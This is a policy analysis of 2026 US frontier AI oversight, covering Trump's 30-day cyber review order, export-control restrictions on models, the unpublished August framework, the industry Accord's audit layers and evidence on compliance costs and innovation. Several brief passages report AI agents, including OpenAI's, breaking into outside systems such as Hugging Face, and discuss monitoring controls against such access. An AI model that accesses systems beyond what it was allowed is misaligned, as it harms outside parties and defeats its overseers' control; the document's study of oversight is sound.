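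The reason was a jump in models' ability to find flaws in software. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's initial fears to Mythos.

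An administration that disliked talk of AI safety could accept this narrow security concern fairly easily. Such a review also gives the government the technology sooner, in time to repair federal systems, so it fits a policy of speed better than a general safety test would.

The rest of the June order supports this reading. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would work with AI companies to find software flaws and distribute patches. He also told homeland security officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

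Officials had considered a much stricter order. In the spring they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, and an early draft would have made review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. A May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off the signing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

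That cut matters commercially. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 90-day wait would use up three-quarters of the gap and a 30-day wait about a quarter. The effect on security is harder to estimate. A browser company may release a fix for a flaw within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need months, so the lost 60 days probably matter most to the slowest defenders. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the security risks.

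### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review with other agencies. In the White House text, it works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They share results with developers "as appropriate".
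2. They set a threshold on that benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials, and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets and guard against insiders who might leak them.
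5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which can come before its public release, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

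The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet the order's definition, although it would have met Biden's. Developers could check for themselves whether a model met Biden's computing threshold, but they have to ask the NSA whether it meets Trump's definition. Secrecy is useful because a published test could show attackers what to look for and let companies train their models to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

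The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. It sets no pass mark and gives officials no power to delay a release, so a developer could submit a model for testing and release it on schedule even after being told that it is dangerous.

Trump also explicitly ruled out the stronger version. Under the section's last clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He gave up little by including it, since Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new statute or an existing power, and the order invokes no such power. The clause also applies only to that section, so it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

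### Restrictions outside the framework

On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic then disabled two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every user, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public and Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. SiliconANGLE reports that officials feared foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure.

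Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it should not become permanent, partly because it kept the model from cybersecurity professionals who could use it. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

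Critics on the right and left concluded that the voluntary review was really a licence. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cites the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof that the order had created involuntary preapproval in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the later framework "voluntary" in name only.

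The description fits the events of June better than it fits the order. Officials restricted Anthropic under export-control law and OpenAI by request, both before the review framework existed. But a request is hard to refuse when a competitor has just had to switch off its best models. Whether the review is voluntary depends on how officials treat a developer that declines it, and no developer is publicly known to have done so.

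Some of the strongest objections came from people who oppose regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing early customers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware pointed to the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that this risk is real. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, warns that release limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Trump had made the same argument against Biden's rules.

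Trump ruled out a licence, which also left companies without the protections that a licensing law usually gives them, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal. His order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The James Madison Institute worries that mandatory review would let officials block models until companies make political concessions. But officials who can restrict a model informally have much the same leverage, and a company finds it harder to challenge them in court.

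### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. It was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

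Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the meeting. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Developers may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release. Several officials run the review, rather than a single agency.

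Companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more useful, because officials examine something close to what customers will get. It also makes the review a greater burden, since a company with a finished model has little other work to do while it waits.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Nolan points out that this touches on companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals ignored. But the restriction starts only when a model is nearly ready to launch, and by then the developer may have used it internally for months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that earlier stage.

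The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry US officials. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have obliged Chinese companies to take part. But for American models, a check before release is more useful when the weights are open, because nobody can recall them afterward. Some American open-weight developers fear that the exclusion will lose them customers, who may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others have noted that companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit from fewer obstacles.

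The secrecy has few defenders outside the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said oversight belonged in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it.

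The clearest known use of the framework is OpenAI's submission of Astra, its first model with what it calls a critical level of cyber capability. Altman said the review was not mandatory but "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process productive. CBS News reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials found problems with Astra or whether OpenAI changed it as a result.

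### The Accord's four layers

The Accord came eight weeks after the August meeting, amid growing alarm about AI agents that had broken into outside systems. It is one page long and subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

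The text starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of what follows. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
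2. An internal team. Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

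The layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. Managers design financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a committee of directors hears the results. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made much of this compulsory for listed companies and created a body to inspect the auditors. The Accord has no such body, and AI evaluators lack the detailed shared standards that accountants work from. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing.

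How useful the audits are depends on what "as intended" means. Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off when a model contacts more than 100 outside computers in an hour, and the model breaks into one business through a single connection. An auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked as its designers intended, but one who judged it against the Accord's aim of preventing break-ins would have to report a failure. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could settle the question either way.

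The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments and no promise to publish the auditors' findings or anything else. Its only statement on later legislation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets this as stopping short of support for legislation now. The 2023 commitments were firmer on this point because the companies intended them to last until regulation replaced them.

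Duball reports that Trump defended self-policing by saying frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine them. If so, the private auditors in the Accord's third layer will struggle too. The difficulty is a reason to give examiners good access and enough expertise, whether they work for a company or the government.

### The deadlines of December and January

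The Accord originally had no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. One of them is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is also investigating AI companies. Crowell & Moring says the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make it due around 1 February 2027.

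On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and agreed on these dates, according to CNA:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
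| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines are for setting up the system, so a company could meet all of them before an auditor has examined any model. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably apply, although an auditor hired in December could help write better standards. The companies only have to aim for the board meeting date, so a company that misses it hasn't clearly broken a promise.

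Still, the dates make the pledge easier to check than it was in September. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that has none will find it hard to argue that the pledge was too vague.

### The Accord beside the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
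| Scope | Most duties cover only new models above a vague level of capability | Frontier models during training and deployment |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts before major public releases, against a list of dangers | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Information sharing | A forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing what companies learn about dangers | Regular meetings to set standards, with no promise to share findings about dangers |
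| Weight security | Limits on access to unreleased weights, and a programme to detect insider threats | No specific promise |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | None |
| Outside checks | Outside red-teamers and rewards for people who find flaws | An external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later |
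| Enforcement | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the text |

The Accord's largest gain over the 2023 commitments is that it also covers training. The 2023 promise to red-team applied before major public releases, so a company could keep it even if an unreleased model broke into someone else's computers. The Accord specifically addresses unintended access to outside systems. A company also has to deal with the problems it finds, whereas it could keep its 2023 promises by finding and reporting them. xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, has signed the Accord.

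Outside auditing is also new. An auditor could check what Wang and colleagues could not see in public documents, but the public would learn the findings only if the company chose to release them.

The most important loss is public reporting, without which outsiders can't compare the six companies or notice that one is falling behind. The Accord also omits any commitment to weight security, which is strange in an agreement with an administration so concerned about China. The companies scored worst on their weight security promise in 2023, and a thief who copies the weights avoids every control the Accord requires. Developers may be protecting their weights anyway, and the August framework has its own security rules for models under review.

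The Accord also leaves out watermarks, rewards for people who report flaws, research on bias and privacy, and the promise to use AI to address society's greatest challenges. Some of these have little to do with catastrophic accidents, and the last was hardly a safety duty. Companies may find a shorter list of promises easier to keep. The older promises still nominally apply to companies that signed both them and the Accord, although the White House gave no sign that it would hold anyone to them.

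### The case for the Accord

The companies and the White House agreed on the Accord less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, while senators failed to agree even on a joint bill. The Accord's first deadlines come about three months after the signing. Anyone who thinks models may become much more dangerous within a year has reason to prefer an imperfect check that starts in January to a better one that Congress might pass in 2028.

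Signing together is also the kind of cooperation Askell and colleagues wanted to encourage, since each company's main rivals take on the same audits. Huang said after the meeting that developers were "moving together as one", Duball reports. That claim is optimistic because the six companies compete, but a shared audit requirement would make it a little more accurate.

The Accord could also make a later law easier to pass and obey. By then auditors would have experience, companies would have paid to set up their teams, and lawmakers could see which parts worked. Companies that have promised audits would struggle to argue that audits are impossible. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the reference to future laws leaves room for a tougher federal regime. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord as a start.

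### The case against

Critics can reply that the companies control nearly every part of the system. They write the standards, choose and pay the auditors, and appoint the directors who hear the results. An auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to interpret "as intended" generously. Competition can make this worse, because a developer that hires a lenient auditor saves time over a rival that hires a strict one. A government list of approved auditors would help. Crowell & Moring reports that California has passed laws to create a process for validating auditors.

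Some of the promised work would have happened without the Accord. Many developers already have internal safety teams, and Illinois law requires annual audits of large developers.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms of AI was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race itself. He probably goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026 without a law requiring it. But those companies were reacting to frightening incidents or their own judgment of the risk. The Accord also has to work in quieter periods, when the auditor's report is inconvenient and a rival is about to launch.

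The Accord may also weaken the pressure for a law. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, said the same week that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Officials who share that view can point to the Accord when asked why there is still no statute.

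The plan to set standards together also poses a legal difficulty. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings among the signatories may raise similar concerns. The companies could fairly easily defend an agreement on how to test for hacking, but an agreement not to release any model until it passes looks more like a restriction on supply, even though it would do more for safety. The president's signature on a one-page pledge cannot exempt such an agreement from antitrust law, but Congress could.

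The audit reports may not stay private indefinitely. From January House Democrats will be able to subpoena them.

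## What the evidence says about the trade-off

Opponents of pre-release review, audits and state AI laws have argued that safety requirements slow innovation. The claim covers three possible effects. A finished model may reach customers later. A developer may spend money and staff time on compliance that it would otherwise spend on research. A founder, an investor or a large company may drop a planned project before it begins. A law could have one of these effects and almost none of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

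### Delay before release

In 2026, officials and legislators considered waits that included 30 days in Trump's June order, 45 days in Warner's bill and 90 days in a draft order that Trump rejected. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about 122 days, which is one measure of how soon customers can get something equally good elsewhere. The three waits equal roughly 25, 37 and 74 percent of that lead.

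The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks, which it recalculated many times from random samples of the results to allow for error. Epoch used a generous standard, under which an open model had caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the estimated lead of closed models grew to six months.

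Epoch gives two other reasons why the true lead may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that people who run private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

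The gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities, the only capabilities that the June order's benchmark covers, at six to seven months as of October 2026.

| Lead over open-weight models | Basis | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
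| 3 months | Low end of Interconnects' range | 33% | 49% | 99% |
| 4 months | Epoch's average | 25% | 37% | 74% |
| 6 months | Epoch's stricter test | 16% | 25% | 49% |
| 7 months | High end of Epoch's cyber estimate | 14% | 21% | 42% |
| 8 months | Epoch's average, doubled to correct for public benchmarks | 12% | 18% | 37% |

The percentages show how much of its lead over open-weight models a closed model would lose if open-weight developers kept to their own schedule. Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 January and an open one matches it on 1 May. A 30-day review cuts the closed model's lead from four months to three. But open-weight developers can also train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. If an open-weight developer can't start until the closed model is on sale, the review delays both models and the closed one keeps its four-month lead.

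The delays also do not add up from one model to the next. If a developer finishes a model every four months and each one waits 30 days, customers still get a new model every four months, always 30 days later than they otherwise would. Progress slows only if the wait holds up work on the next model. The August framework could have that effect because it limits employees' access to a model under review. A company that uses each model to help build the next would lose research time as well as sales.

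The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) also raises the worry that a 30-day pause gives China more time to steal from American companies and overtake them. But a thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, whether or not the model is on sale. A review makes theft more likely only if the government's secure environment is easier to break into than the company's own.

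A government review delays a model's release least when it runs alongside the developer's own tests. Those tests took more than six months for GPT-4, so a 30-day review could have run without delaying its release. The August framework leaves less room for this overlap because the models to be reviewed are nearly finished.

Each company also loses less by waiting if all its American rivals wait equally long. A company that finishes a month before its nearest competitor still reaches customers a month earlier, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two. Equal waiting doesn't help against open-weight developers, whom the August framework doesn't cover. Customers also get the better model later, whoever makes it.

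The delay can be much longer if models have to queue. Epoch's data include at least eight closed models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released between 5 February and 23 April 2026, leaving out "mini", "nano" and "pro" versions. Suppose all eight had needed a 30-day review, and a single team had reviewed them one at a time. Counting from 5 February, the team would have finished the eighth on day 240. That model was ready on day 77, so it would have waited more than five months, which is longer than Epoch's estimate of the whole lead. To keep every wait to 30 days, the government would have needed enough staff to review five models at once in early March.

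Some of those models would probably have fallen below the threshold for review. But the government also has few evaluators. Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants mandatory vetting, argues in *Check Before Launch* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically.

A deadline protects developers from long waits, but it can weaken the review. Under one proposal for mandatory evaluation, a developer could release its model if the Center had not finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would then constrain developers only to the extent that the Center had the capacity to carry out evaluations. Legislators who want reviews to be both quick and thorough therefore have to fund more evaluators.

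The government's interventions in summer 2026 give some idea of how companies cope with real delays. By Tech Policy Press' count, Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for nineteen days after the export-control order, and the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. Those periods equal about 16 and 11 percent of a four-month lead. Both companies remained among the leading developers. Still, the order took away models that customers were already using, which is more disruptive than a planned wait, so a predictable 30-day review might well harm a developer less than a sudden 19-day shutdown.

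Some critics think that short leads undermine the whole case for speed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. This is a good reply to officials who hope for lasting dominance, but it is less persuasive to a company such as Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Although a short lead is less valuable than a long one, a delay of the same length uses up a larger share of it.

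The security benefit of delaying a model's release for review depends on what defenders do during the delay. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If defenders use the delay to publish fixes that they can't yet deliver to users, they may help attackers who have only older models.

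### Money and staff

Many of the published cost estimates concern European law and ordinary AI products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an impact assessment of the act in which an average AI product costs €170,000 to develop and €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of that, to keep compliant. The paper suggests that the real cost is higher. The percentage is large mainly because the product is cheap. For a model that costs a billion euros to train, €29,277 would be about 0.003 percent, although complying with a law on frontier models would take much more work.

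The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) covers models closer to the frontier. It uses the European Parliament's version of the rules for general-purpose models, which The Future Society considered the most heavy-handed. It estimates that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wanted stricter rules and used the result to argue for them, but it also says that its assumptions were very conservative.

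Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, added up the costs of hardware, energy and staff for the most computation-heavy models. They found that the total had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. For a billion-dollar model, The Future Society's range for compliance costs would be $700,000 to $13.4 million. If training costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and compliance costs stayed fixed, compliance costs as a share of training costs would fall to about a sixth of their original level within two years.

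*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of the state's RAISE Act from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advocates of safety laws play down the costs. Its author asked leading language models to read the act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, the equivalent of roughly half to one and a third full-time jobs.

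At an assumed $300 an hour, the higher figure comes to $843,000. That is 0.17 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's main duties apply. The method is weak because nobody timed any actual work, and a language model may repeat estimates from its training data. AEI also made its estimate before legislators amended the act. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a frontier developer could easily pay it.

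Estimates of compliance hours omit the loss a developer would take if a model tested badly and couldn't be released. A developer that had to shelve a billion-dollar model under a ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one in SB 1047, would lose far more than its compliance budget. The cost of a safety duty therefore depends mostly on whether it can stop a release. These estimates are a reasonable guide to the cost of disclosure laws such as SB 53 but a poor guide to the cost of SB 1047.

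The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asks developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks, doesn't settle the matter either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code's only statement on cost is that this work "merits significant investment of time and resources." The article also cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward for a "high-risk" system, the act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The estimate therefore doesn't apply directly to frontier models.

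Developers say little about what they spend on safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

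Twenty percent of a frontier developer's computing power is worth far more than any of the compliance estimates. The expensive part of safety is probably research and testing, and no American statute sets a minimum budget for either. When a company complains about the cost of a disclosure law, that cost is therefore a small part of what it could spend on safety. Staff time may also be a constraint, because only a limited number of specialists can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and writing reports for regulators takes time they could use to improve the tests.

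*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for putting duties on a few large developers. It discusses a demanding one, which requires a developer to present a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. The paper argues that the developers covered would have the resources to bear the expense and legal uncertainty. A regulator overseeing only a few companies could also review each case faster and more thoroughly, which would shorten the queues.

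Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a larger company's. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* illustrates this with two hypothetical companies, one with ten times the revenue of the other. Tripling the fixed part of their compliance costs would take another 20 percent of the smaller company's revenue and another 2 percent of the larger one's.

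Engine, a group that represents start-ups, sent Congress a letter citing two estimates of what the EU's AI Act would cost a company (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Documents for the Record*, 2025). An EU-funded estimate was well over $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year afterward, while a think tank estimated an initial cost of nearly half a million dollars. A start-up at the earliest funding stage has around $50,000 a month to spend, so even the lower initial cost would use up four months of its money. Engine also reported that start-ups pay $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or amends a privacy law.

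These costs are serious, but the revenue thresholds in frontier laws spare start-ups most of them. However, a company just below a threshold may have a reason to stay below it.

### Projects never begun

Researchers can't count the products a law prevented, so they compare outcomes before and after it took effect, or between places with and without it. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018.

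Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The loss of old apps may not have mattered much if few people used them. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, so fewer attempts probably mean fewer successes. The economists modeled how apps enter the market and how people choose them, and estimated that GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

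The main weakness is the lack of a clean comparison. Few apps were clearly outside the law's reach, because an app in the store can have users both in Europe and elsewhere. Google was also changing its own rules for developers in the same period. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared changes in investment in European and American technology companies after the law took effect. Relative to the American companies, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount per deal by 39.6 percent. The declines were largest for the youngest companies. But the data covered only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. Some of the money may also have moved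 to the United States, in which case the comparison counts it twice, as both a European loss and an American gain.

The two studies are fairly good evidence that a broad, costly law can discourage people from starting small companies. They are much weaker evidence about frontier developers, for three reasons. The GDPR applied to almost every organisation that handled Europeans' personal data, including people who made apps in their spare time, while SB 53's main duties apply only to very large companies. The GDPR also restricted the use of data for advertising, which many app businesses depended on. And a newcomer to frontier AI already needs a great deal of money, as Cottier and colleagues emphasise, so a million dollars in compliance costs is unlikely to keep it out.

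The tendency of companies to drop the projects with the least expected profit first probably does carry over. For a frontier developer, these may include open-weight releases, which bring in little direct revenue but could expose the company to liability for what strangers do with the model. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next image-and-text Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Europeans went without the model, but Meta still released it elsewhere. A developer can't avoid American law so easily, because the United States is its home and largest market.

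Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the larger lesson that many people draw from Europe. Democrats on the House committee entered her 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, into the same hearing record as Engine's letter. She argues that Europe has fewer large technology companies than the United States mainly for reasons other than digital regulation:

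- Capital markets: European companies have less access to venture capital and to deep stock markets, so promising ones often look to America for money.
- Market fragmentation: a company that expands across Europe still meets different languages, national laws and consumer habits, while an American one starts with a huge home market.
- Failure: harsher bankruptcy laws and a stronger stigma make founders less willing to take risks.
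- Talent: the United States has attracted more skilled immigrants, who have founded or co-founded more than half of its billion-dollar start-ups.

Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant before the GDPR took effect, so the law can't explain why they emerged in the United States. American companies also have to follow European rules when they sell in Europe, where they have done very well.

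Bradford's argument is compatible with the GDPR studies. She shows that regulation is probably not the main cause of Europe's lag, but leaves open how much each law contributed. A privacy law could have halved the number of new apps even if weak capital markets did far more to hold Europe back.

Her explanation is mostly reassuring for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have access to enormous capital, a large home market and researchers from around the world, and a safety duty removes none of these. If she is right, restricting skilled immigration could damage the American lead more than requiring audits would. But her point about fragmentation gives some support to companies that want one national standard, because fifty different state laws would recreate one of the conditions she thinks held Europe back.

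### Evidence that safety helps innovation

Supporters of regulation sometimes argue that safety rules speed up innovation. Abiri writes that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows toward regulated markets, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) also call the choice between innovation and regulation a false one in *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard working paper. They propose standards that government and industry set together, with a market of private auditors to check compliance. They draw on interviews with industry leaders and members of Congress and an analysis of 150 AI bills. This evidence helps show where the two sides might agree, but it can't show how rules affect innovation.

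The environmental comparison has more research behind it. Abiri cites Porter and van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed pollution rules can lead companies to innovate in ways that offset some or all of the cost. He also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

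This suggests that rules steer innovation more than they increase it. Emission limits encouraged carmakers to work on cleaner cars, and duties to test AI models could similarly encourage better tests and stronger protection of model weights. But this is weak evidence that such duties would also produce more capable models. Abiri's example is overstated, since Tesla and BYD also benefited from large government subsidies.

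The more common version of the claim, which officials have repeated since 2019, is that safety builds trust and trust increases adoption. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Some results fit the claim. People in emerging economies both trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries did, and 70 percent of all respondents thought AI needed regulation. But 66 percent said they used AI regularly, while only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it, so distrust is a weaker obstacle to adoption than the claim implies.

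A survey also can't show whether trust leads to use, or whether people come to trust what they use. An experiment can better separate cause from effect, and the most relevant one suggests the opposite. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, showed more than a thousand American managers information about different proposed AI regulations, chosen at random. Managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency. They also became less willing to adopt AI and planned to spend more on strategy and ethics and less on training staff and buying software.

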